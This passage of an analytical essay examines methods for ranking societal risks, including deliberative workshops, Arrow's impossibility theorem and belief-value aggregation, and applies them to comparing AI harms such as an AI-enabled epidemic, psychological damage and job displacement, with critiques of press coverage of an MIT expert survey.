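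This is plausible for radon, where the first step can be as simple as telling people to test their homes. But Morgenstern had not done the analysis to support either suspicion, and some problems are neglected because nobody knows what to do about them. His reply also depends on comparing the size of a risk with the effort already spent on it, so a ranking by size alone cannot support it.

A stronger reply is that no agency can evaluate every possible solution to every problem, and a rough ranking narrows the search. The Science Advisory Board's committee worked this way, choosing 13 problems, nine of which had ranked high in 1987, and listing 60 measures against them. It proposed judging measures by the size and likelihood of the risk reduction, the cost, and the speed of implementation. Its main recommendation was that EPA look for "opportunities for the greatest risk reduction", so the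 committee conceded much of what the critics wanted.

According to the publisher's account of *Worst Things First?*, participants generally agreed that there were several legitimate ways to direct the nation's resources but clashed over how those ways fit together. Ranking problems and comparing solutions seem compatible if the ranking is used only to choose which problems to examine and the comparison is used to choose what to fund.

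### The Carnegie Mellon method

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University then tried to make the ranking itself more reliable. Granger Morgan, who also wrote about the limits of expert elicitation, Baruch Fischhoff and their colleagues had two complaints about earlier exercises. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, found that most had described risks in ways that were hard to compare, and that nobody had tested whether the results were valid or whether another group would reproduce them. Their method has five steps:

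1. Experts define the risks and divide them into categories, preferably ones that match the responsibilities of the organisation that will use the ranking.
2. They choose the attributes that matter, such as deaths in an average year, the most deaths in a single event, and how well science understands the risk.
3. They write a summary sheet of about four pages for each risk, always in the same format, with a table of the attributes on the front page.
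4. Members of the public or other participants rank the risks alone, then as a group, and then alone again.
5. Analysts measure how far the participants agree and find out where they differ.

Experts therefore supply the facts and participants the values, which each expert in the MIT study had to combine in a single answer.

Participants rank the risks in two ways. In the holistic ranking, they read the sheets and put the risks in order of overall concern. In the multi-attribute ranking, they state how much each attribute matters to them, and the organisers calculate an order from their answers, much as the drug panels did with weights. Participants then compare the two orders.

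Suppose a participant says that deaths matter most but ranks a frightening risk with few deaths above a dull one with many. The ranking calculated from the participant's stated weights will reverse the two. The participant may then decide that fear distorted the holistic ranking, or that the weights left out something important, such as whether people can protect themselves. Neither ranking automatically overrides the other, so the calculation serves as a check on judgment, whereas the drug panels used it to produce the final score.

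The check can mislead if participants forget that an attribute's importance, like a swing weight, depends on how much the listed risks differ on it. They have at least read the sheets before they answer, and the Carnegie Mellon team also gave them a large chart ranking all the risks separately on each attribute.

### Tests with a fictional school

The team tested the method on an imaginary middle school with 22 health and safety risks, including infectious diseases, accidental injuries, lightning and plane crashes. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Kara Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) reports a trial with 218 risk managers. The holistic and calculated rankings were reasonably consistent for both individuals and groups. Different groups also produced similar rankings, even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most. Consistency and agreement were lower for a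 set of risks the researchers call "high-variance".

The researchers measured agreement by averaging the correlations between every pair of participants' rankings, where 1 means that everyone gave the same order. Agreement rose from 0.59 at the start to 0.86 at the end. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants rated their satisfaction with their group's ranking at 4.76 and the group's willingness to consider different views at 5.12.

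Satisfaction matters if an agency wants people to accept a ranking, but it is weak evidence that the ranking is right, because a group can be pleased with a discussion that led everyone to the same mistake. The consistency between the two kinds of ranking is better evidence, since it suggests that people were applying fairly stable values. But both rankings use the same summary sheets, so they could agree even if the sheets were wrong.

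### Disasters and terrorist attacks

School risks are less varied than AI harms. Russell Lundberg applied the method to a more varied set of risks in his RAND doctoral dissertation, *Comparing Homeland Security Risks Using a Deliberative Risk Ranking Methodology* (2013), and continued the work with Henry Willis. They compared ten hazards, from tornadoes, which strike every year, to a terrorist nuclear explosion, which has never happened.

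Lundberg and Willis (2015) drew on more than 400 reports for the summaries they describe in *Assessing Homeland Security Risks*. Each summary covered 17 attributes, including deaths, economic damage, displaced households, environmental damage and psychological harm. They gave low, best and high estimates where they could, and used descriptive levels when the data did not support a number, as with psychological harm.

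Twenty-six members of the public took part in three workshops in Pittsburgh and Santa Monica in late 2012. Each workshop lasted five to six hours and produced one group ranking.

| Hazard | Place by average final ranking | Place in groups 1, 2 and 3 | Place by expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 1 |
| Hurricanes | 2 | 4, 3, 2 | 4 (tied) |
| Earthquakes | 3 | 2, 4, 3 | 3 |
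| Tornadoes | 4 | 6, 6, 4 | 4 (tied) |
| Terrorist nuclear explosion | 5 | 3, 1, 6 | 2 |
| Terrorist bombings | 6 | 7, 5, 5 | 7 |
| Toxic chemical accidents | 7 | 5, 7, 8 | 8 |
| Oil spills | 8 | 8, 8, 7 | 9 |
| Anthrax attacks | 9 | 9, 10, 9 | 6 |
| Cyberattacks on infrastructure | 10 | 10, 9, 10 | 10 |

Participants were more concerned about natural disasters than about attacks. The Department of Homeland Security's strategic review emphasized terrorism, which accounted for four of its six main drivers of risk, while natural disasters accounted for one. The participants were volunteers, mostly recruited through online advertisements, so the result does not show what Americans in general would conclude. The low ranking of cyberattacks also reflects the evidence available in 2012.

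The nuclear explosion is the most useful case for AI. One group ranked it first and another sixth, and individual rankings were spread almost evenly from top to bottom, so its fifth place averages conflicting opinions. Some participants argued that no terrorist had ever used a nuclear weapon, and others that weapons always spread eventually. The summary sheets could not resolve this disagreement, because this hazard also had the widest range of estimates. People disagree about AI catastrophes in the same way, and a summary sheet is unlikely to resolve that disagreement either.

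Agreement among individuals rose in all three groups, from 0.29 to 0.77, from 0.44 to 0.54 and from 0.15 to 0.54, although the smallest increase could have been due to chance. As in Delphi studies, this convergence could reflect either learning or conformity. Participants reported learning more from the discussion than they had known beforehand, and they could depart from the group's ranking in their final private one. The group's ranking predicted those final rankings more strongly than people's own first rankings did, with regression coefficients of 0.66 and 0.36, which is consistent with both explanations.

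*Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compares the workshops with a nationally representative survey that asked for quicker, more intuitive judgments, and reports evidence that deliberation worked as intended. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* explains that the Department of Homeland Security had to add to the method when it compared threats that cross the country's borders, such as drugs, diseases and terrorism, because a ranking alone does not show how far apart the risks are.

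The summary sheets have proved useful on their own. In 2016 the department asked RAND to assess natural and human-made threats for its strategic planning, and RAND (2018) presents the results in similar sheets.

### A summary sheet for AI harms

For AI, the sheets would have to show uncertainty, catastrophic potential and distress side by side. Here is part of such a comparison, with invented figures for a five-year period. Each cell gives low, best and high estimates.

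| | Psychological damage | Job displacement | AI-enabled epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 100; 1,000; 10,000 | 50; 500; 5,000 | 100; 1,000; 10,000 |
| Most deaths in a single event | A few | A few | 1 million |
| Expected cases of serious distress | 100,000; 1 million; 10 million | 50,000; 500,000; 5 million | 1,000; 10,000; 100,000 |
| Main evidence | Surveys and short trials | Employment statistics | Forecasts and tests of AI models |

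The epidemic's expected deaths are calculated from a 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% chance that a million people die. Psychological damage has the same expected deaths, so a panel that saw only the top row would call the two equal. The epidemic looks far worse on the second row, and psychological damage does on the third. Participants could see that they were trading off one row against the other, which would not be visible in a single severity score.

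The homeland security workshops suggest how people would use such a sheet. Participants cared most about the greatest number of deaths in a single event, the average number of deaths, and severe injuries. "Combined uncertainty" was among the three attributes they cared about least. People may therefore ignore uncertainty if it appears only in its own row, so a sheet should print the range beside every estimate, as this one does.

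The hardest question is who would write the estimates. The concerned and sceptical camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration would fill in the epidemic's column very differently, and participants who know little about AI would rely heavily on whichever version they received. The organisers could print both camps' estimates with a short argument for each. This would probably leave participants as divided as they were about nuclear terrorism, but it would make the disagreement visible.

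### Cost and the number of risks

The method is expensive. EPA's *Continued Development of Methods for Characterizing and Ranking Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks* records a two-year grant of $235,504 to finish developing it and extend it to environmental risks. A new exercise can reuse the procedure, but somebody still has to research and write each sheet. For AI, they would also have to revise the sheets often, since new models can change the risks and the evidence.

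The method also works only for short lists. Earlier studies asked people to rank between 6 and 14 risks at a time, because longer lists become confusing. Sheets for the MIT study's 24 risks would fill 96 pages, and if the time grew in proportion, a workshop would last 12 to 14 hours. The organisers could merge the 24 into about ten broader risks, though merging can change the order. They could also give different groups different parts of the list, with a few risks in common to connect the rankings. Or they could use a cheaper survey to choose the ten risks that most need comparison, and include some that ranked low on severity but worried many experts, such as overreliance on AI.

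## How the cases compare, and how a ranking can misdirect safety work

The seven exercises used mostly different methods. The last row of the table describes the rankings by EPA staff. The later Carnegie Mellon groups each agreed on a single ranking.

| Exercise | Who judges | What they judge | How unlike harms come together | How judgments come together | One order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT expert study | 272 AI specialists, each in their own fields | Chance that each of 24 AI risks reaches each severity level | Anchors put deaths, money and rights on the same levels | Mean | Yes |
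| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 169 experts and superforecasters | Probability of catastrophe or extinction | Only deaths count | Median | Yes, but AI is a single entry |
| World Economic Forum survey | 1,302 leaders and experts | "Likely impact" of 33 risks | Each respondent decides privately | Mean | One for each time horizon |
| UK National Risk Register | Government departments, with outside reviewers | Likelihood and impact of a worst-case scenario | Seven dimensions, by an unpublished formula | Discussion | No, a grid |
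| UK drug harms study | A panel of specialists | 20 drugs on 16 criteria | Swing weights | Discussion | Yes |
| Global Burden of Disease | The public compares health states, and researchers count cases and deaths | Loss of health | Healthy years lost | Statistical model | Yes, for health only |
| US environmental rankings | About 75 EPA managers and experts | 31 environmental problems | They stay on four separate lists | Discussion | No, four |

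Only the MIT study separately rated risks similar to psychological damage, job displacement and an AI-enabled catastrophe. The others treated AI as one risk, left it out or were not about AI.

If all seven methods were applied to these three harms, each harm's rank would depend heavily on the units available. A catastrophe ranks highest when deaths are counted without limit, as they are when harm is measured in healthy years. The MIT scale stops distinguishing between death tolls at a million, and the UK scale at a thousand. Psychological damage can rank high if distress has its own unit or criterion, but the MIT rubric has no column for it and the tournament counts it only if it causes deaths. Job displacement quickly reaches the top of the MIT scale through lost wages, but a measure based on healthy years leaves it out unless an analyst adds a conversion from life satisfaction.

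### What Arrow's theorem rules out

A better rule for combining the orders cannot remove this dependence on method entirely. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about turning several rankings into one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains that the things ranked can be almost anything, including policies, public projects and election candidates. For a panel ranking harms, the theorem concerns four requirements:

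1. The rule works whatever order each expert gives.
2. If every expert puts one harm above another, so does the panel.
3. The panel's order of two harms depends only on how the experts order those two, and not on what else is on the list.
4. The result is a complete and consistent order, so if X is above Y and Y is above Z, X is above Z.

With three or more harms, the only rule that meets all four conditions is to copy one expert's ranking every time. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Arrow impossibility theorem* calls that expert a dictator. The result surprised people because the conditions, as the entry describes them, are innocuous.

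An invented example shows how a sensible rule can fail:

| | Worst | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Catastrophe | Psychological damage | Job displacement |
| Expert 2 | Psychological damage | Job displacement | Catastrophe |
| Expert 3 | Job displacement | Catastrophe | Psychological damage |

Two of the three experts ranked catastrophe above psychological damage, two ranked psychological damage above job displacement, and two ranked job displacement above catastrophe. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle, with no harm ranked worst.

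The same table could describe one person with three criteria. Catastrophe might be worst for deaths, psychological damage for distress and job displacement for livelihoods, with the other ranks as shown in the table. Arrow's theorem then applies to criteria as it does to voters, if the person uses only the order in which each criterion ranks the harms and any combination of those orders is possible. The "dictator" is a criterion, such as deaths, that settles every comparison. Some people would accept that, although it means one extra expected death outweighs any amount of depression.

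A panel can escape the theorem by using more information than the rank order of the harms on each criterion. Swing weights add this information by fixing how much a step on one criterion matters compared with a step on another. Scores alone are not enough, because the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains if distances on each scale are meaningful but nothing connects the units of different scales. The weights or exchange rates that critics find arbitrary therefore make a single order possible.

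The World Economic Forum's averages avoid the problem in a similar way, by assuming that a 6 means the same from every respondent. The MIT study's vote for three top concerns doesn't provide comparable scores, and it breaks the third requirement because splitting one risk into two entries can change which of the others comes first. Another option is to leave some pairs of harms unranked.

### When experts agree for opposite reasons

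Arrow's theorem treats each expert's order as given. But an order of risks combines beliefs about how probable each harm is with values about how bad it would be. A panel may want to pool the two separately, so that its probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities, and its values only on their values. It may also want to adopt any probability on which everyone agrees, and never to choose an option when everyone prefers another. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved that a panel can guarantee all of this only by taking its probabilities from a single member.

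In a hypothetical case, two experts compare an epidemic that would kill a million people with ten million cases of depression that are certain to occur.

| | Chance of the epidemic | Cases of depression as bad as one death | Expected harm of the epidemic, in cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10% | 50 | 5 million |
| Expert B | 0.4% | 2,000 | 8 million |
| Panel, using the average of each column | 5.2% | 1,025 | 53 million |

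Both experts rank the depression first, because its total of ten million is higher than their totals for the epidemic, five million and eight million. Yet multiplying the panel's average probability by its average value makes the epidemic more than five times as bad as the depression. If the organisers used the same answers but averaged the experts' final totals instead, the epidemic would come to 6.5 million and the depression would rank first.

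The two experts agree only because their disagreements cancel out. If A persuaded B that the chance was 10%, B would rank the epidemic far ahead. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. He argues that although each person may have good reasons, their shared preference gives an outside observer no reason to adopt it unless they also share their reasons.

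*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) illustrates the point with a duel. Two gentlemen each value winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5. Each thinks he has an 85% chance of winning, so each expects a gain of 0.1 and wants to fight. They cannot both be right about their chances. If an observer averages their values, the duel scores −2 whoever wins. Gilboa and his colleagues conclude that the group has to respect unanimity only when everyone agrees on the probabilities. With that weaker requirement, the impossibility disappears, and the group can use one weighted sum of its members' probabilities and another of their values.

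Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, also requires the group to respond consistently to new evidence. The rules that meet this requirement still combine values by a weighted sum but combine beliefs geometrically. With equal weights, the epidemic in the example then has an estimated chance of about 2.1% and an expected harm of 21 million cases, down from the earlier figures but still more than the depression's expected harm.

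The practical objection is that a panel would look foolish if it published an order that every member rejected. Organisers could avoid this by publishing the probabilities and values separately. Both experts would then see why the order differed from their own, and might discover that they had reached the same order from different probabilities and values. This is hard to check in the MIT study because each expert's answer combined probabilities with values.

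### How the press reported five risks

Coverage of the MIT results shows how a scoring artefact can spread into the news. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* listed the five risks with the highest mean severity, which are not the five with the highest chance of catastrophe. False information had a 12.8% chance of catastrophe, lower than misalignment (about 17%) and governance failure (about 14%). It was in the top five because the mean treats the steps on the severity scale as equal.

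Axios also reported that the chances of the five risks it listed stayed above 10% with mitigations. That is true of only three of them, and not of competitive dynamics or false information. The other two risks that stayed above 10% were environmental harm and the combined category of inequality and unemployment, and Axios listed neither. Its story therefore left out job displacement in the scenario with mitigations, where that risk stood out.

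Two days later, International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reported in its headline that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. The figure it relied on, 21.5%, was the average probability experts gave that such capabilities would cause catastrophic harm. An expert could be certain that AI will have dangerous capabilities and still put the chance of catastrophe at 5%. The article also called the five risks the "top five concerns", although the study had a separate question about top concerns, which produced a different list.

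The university's own article for business leaders was more careful with the numbers. Burnham correctly named the five risks that stayed at or above 10% with mitigations. But its headline called the most severe risks the "most urgent", though the study did not assess what anyone should do first.

### Dams, reactors and aircraft

Claims about the 10% line also grew stronger as they were repeated. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues call the line a descriptive reference level, "not an objective threshold". In their discussion, they write that "many" risk-governance frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable, and that this would be "likely" to trigger mandatory mitigation. MIT's public summary refers to "most established" frameworks instead of "many" and omits "likely". PPC Land, a marketing news site, described 10% as a level at which mitigation becomes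 legally required.

Saeri and colleagues support the comparison with two documents on dam safety. One is from the Bureau of Reclamation, a US agency that runs large dams. In its chart, the limit for each dam is either a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure a year or 0.001 expected deaths a year, depending on how many people a failure would kill. A 10% chance of catastrophe over five years is about 2.1% a year, roughly 200 times the first limit. If the catastrophe killed a million people, the expected toll would be about 21,000 deaths a year, compared with one death a year for a thousand dams at the second limit.

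If the 10% refers to deaths, the risk is far too high by the dam standard, even allowing for the difference between one dam and a worldwide technology. The MIT study also counts a $100 billion loss that kills nobody as catastrophic. Such a loss would add nothing to the expected deaths on the bureau's chart, and the limit on dam failures exists to protect people living downstream. The same 10% can therefore be millions of times above a safety limit or outside its scope, depending on which outcome the experts had in mind, and the published averages do not show which it was.

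The US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) considers economic and environmental risk when it judges levees, but it has a separate matrix for risk to life. It can apply that matrix without deciding how many dollars equal a death.

In MIT Sloan's announcement, Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, made a broader comparison, saying that nuclear power and aviation would treat risks at that level as intolerable. Those industries also define their worst events in physical terms. US nuclear regulators use a benchmark of about one in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor's core. Aviation regulators define a catastrophic failure of an airliner as one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many people, and they want the chance of each such failure to be about one in a billion per flight hour. Neither standard supports a claim about a purely financial loss.

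The bureau's limits are not legal triggers either. It tells its engineers that an estimate above a limit is not enough to justify action. They must write a case that also considers the dam's design, condition and performance, and that case can support leaving a dam unrepaired when its estimate is above the limit or repairing one whose estimate is below it.

### Documented effects and possible ones

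The documented effects of the MIT ranking are headlines, advice to executives and policy recommendations. The recommendations depend on the ranking to different degrees. MIT's call for substantial mitigations relies on the 10% comparison, so the problem with financial losses applies to it. Its call for enforceable rules would still hold if the 24 risks were completely reordered, because it relies mainly on the finding that developers and governments have the most responsibility while users and the public are the most vulnerable.

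So far there is no evidence that the ranking has changed a budget or a law, but it could. A foundation that trusted the Axios list might move money from misalignment research to work on false information. A ministry might leave unemployment out of an AI strategy because it was not in the top five. Such a change would be hard to attribute to the study, since governments and funders read many reports and have their own reasons for what they decide.

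The research team's next project could misdirect safety work more directly. MIT Sloan reports that the team will examine public documents from AI developers and large companies to see whether their responses are proportionate to the experts' concern. If the team judges this by mean severity, it could fault a company for doing more about misalignment than about false information, or approve of one that ignores emotional dependence on chatbots, which is part of a risk that ranked 20th. The team could reduce this danger by repeating the comparison using the chance of catastrophe and the experts' top concerns.

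### Why the worst risk may not come first

Even if a panel could rank the risks perfectly by severity, a funder would still need to know how much harm the next dollar could prevent. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask which mitigations work or how tractable each risk is, and that they prioritized risks by perceived danger rather than by costs and benefits.

The next example uses the invented figures for healthy years lost from the earlier comparison of the three harms, with the catastrophe at a 1% chance. It adds invented figures for existing spending and for how much of the harm a doubling of that spending would remove. The formula is:

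harm prevented = expected harm × share removed by one doubling × number of doublings

The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of new total spending divided by existing spending. For an extra $10 million, the results are:

| | Epidemic | Psychological damage | Job displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm, in healthy years | 350,000 | 72,500 | 71,000 |
| Existing spending | $1 billion | $10 million | $500 million |
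| Share removed by one doubling | 20% | 5% | 10% |
| Doublings that $10 million buys | 0.014 | 1 | 0.029 |
| Healthy years saved | About 1,000 | About 3,600 | About 200 |
| Cost per healthy year | About $10,000 | About $2,800 | About $49,000 |

Psychological damage is about a fifth as bad as the epidemic, and it is the hardest of the three to reduce. It still comes first because current spending on it is so low that another $10 million would double it. If spending on the epidemic were $100 million instead of $1 billion, the same $10 million would save about 9,600 healthy years there, and the epidemic would come first.

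The answer also depends on the size of the budget. After roughly $40 million, psychological damage is no longer so neglected, so the next dollar does more good if it is spent on the epidemic. A funder with $1 billion should give about $910 million to the epidemic and the rest to psychological damage. A small foundation and a large government could therefore have opposite priorities even if they agreed on every number in the table.

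These extra figures are often harder to estimate than severity. Nobody knows whether doubling the work on AI-enabled epidemics would remove 20% of the risk or 2%. But leaving these figures out amounts to assuming that every risk is equally tractable and neglected, which is almost certainly false. A severe risk that no available measure can reduce may call for a different kind of response. Saeri and colleagues mention restricting deployment, pausing frontier development and helping society adapt.

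### Tiers

An organisation can avoid false precision by sorting risks into a few tiers, as the Bureau of Reclamation does with its dams. Because the Bureau does not expect risk estimates for different dams to be fully consistent, it gives each dam one of five ratings, from immediate to low priority. The ratings take into account the dam's condition, any direct evidence that a failure has begun, and how confident the engineers are, as well as the estimates.

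The bureau's confidence in a risk estimate affects what it does as well as how soon. If a risk looks high and the engineers are confident, they work on reducing it. If their confidence is low, they first try to understand the risk better. Applied to AI, this would mean putting money straight into preventing a well-documented harm such as fraud, but first studying a possible catastrophe on which expert estimates differ a hundredfold. The rule needs a limit, however, because the best evidence about an AI catastrophe might not come until it happens, whereas an inspection may provide better evidence about a dam.

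A risk just above a tier's cutoff can also get much more attention than one just below it. The bureau reduces this problem by assigning the rating last, after the engineers have argued for or against action. An AI panel that set its tiers from severity scores alone would have the same problem as the 10% line.

### Partial orders and separate lists

A partial order keeps only the comparisons that hold under every reasonable set of weights. In the following invented example, a panel scores four AI harms for deaths and distress, but agrees only that deaths should get 40% to 70% of the weight.

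| | Deaths | Distress | Overall, 40% on deaths | Overall, 70% on deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 100 | 0 | 40 | 70 |
| Psychological damage | 20 | 100 | 68 | 44 |
| Job displacement | 10 | 55 | 37 | 23.5 |
| Fraud | 5 | 40 | 26 | 15.5 |

The overall score changes linearly with the weight, so a harm that outranks another at both ends of the range outranks it everywhere in between. Five of the six pairs keep the same order across the range. Catastrophe and psychological damage both rank above job displacement, and all three rank above fraud. Only the order of catastrophe and psychological damage depends on the weight, so the panel can report those two as unordered and explain that putting more weight on deaths ranks the catastrophe higher.

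The result depends on who decides which weights are reasonable. If weights from 20% to 80% are allowed, catastrophe can rank first or last, and only the three comparisons among the other harms stay the same. Those three hold for any weights, because psychological damage scores higher than job displacement on both criteria, and job displacement scores higher than fraud on both. Separate lists like EPA's are the extreme case, in which every set of weights counts as reasonable.

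Choices other than the weights can also produce artefacts, so a panel could publish how its ranking changes when it varies the value of each severity level, the pooling rule, the time horizon or the way it divides the list. It might report that weapons ranked above false information in 95 of 100 versions, while weapons and power centralisation changed places in half of them. The 95 would not be a probability, because the analysts choose which versions to run and could include many that are nearly identical. Outsiders can already run many of these tests on the MIT data, though not on the anchors.

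### The case for one list

Someone has to divide a single budget, and any division implies an order of importance. If a panel provides four lists or an unordered pair, whoever lobbies hardest may decide the split, or the money may stay where it was last year. A single list makes the panel's trade-offs public, so critics can challenge them directly. Most of the criticism of the MIT rubric is possible only because the researchers published it.

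A single list is also much easier to remember than a partial order, which matters to a minister with little time. It can draw attention to a neglected risk even if it ranks that risk in the wrong place. The impossibility theorems don't count against this use, because they show only that every method has awkward consequences, not whether a particular order is good enough for a particular decision.

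These advantages are greatest when people use a list to start a discussion rather than to settle it. A government that sees weapons ranked first can reasonably ask what it is doing about them. But if it cuts its work on the risk in 20th place because of its rank, it is relying on the least reliable part of the ranking.

### How current frameworks select risks

Some rules and company policies avoid the problem by selecting risks without ranking them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code does not rank the four or convert them to a common unit.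 Each developer sets its own tiers for each risk, usually based on what a model can do, and decides in advance which tiers are acceptable.

The developer must also look for other risks that could affect society on a large scale. The code's examples include risks to public mental health and economic security, so psychological damage and job displacement could qualify, but the developer has to decide whether they do. An AI-enabled epidemic is already on the mandatory list. Making four risks mandatory and leaving the rest to the developer amounts to a coarse ranking with two tiers.

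Anthropic described a broader approach in April 2025. Its harm framework covers physical, psychological, economic and societal harm, and harm to people's autonomy. For each kind, staff consider factors such as likelihood, scale, duration, who is affected, how much the technology contributes and how feasible mitigation is. The MIT severity scale left out the last two. The company handles catastrophic risks mainly through a separate policy with its own capability thresholds and safeguards, so staff do not have to rank a small chance of mass death against common forms of distress on one scale.

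This approach works well for deciding which safeguards a model needs, because a developer can require the model to pass several tests. It helps less when the same engineers could work on either suicide prevention or biosecurity. The framework has no published formula for weighing its factors, so outsiders cannot tell how the company makes that choice or whether it would choose consistently.
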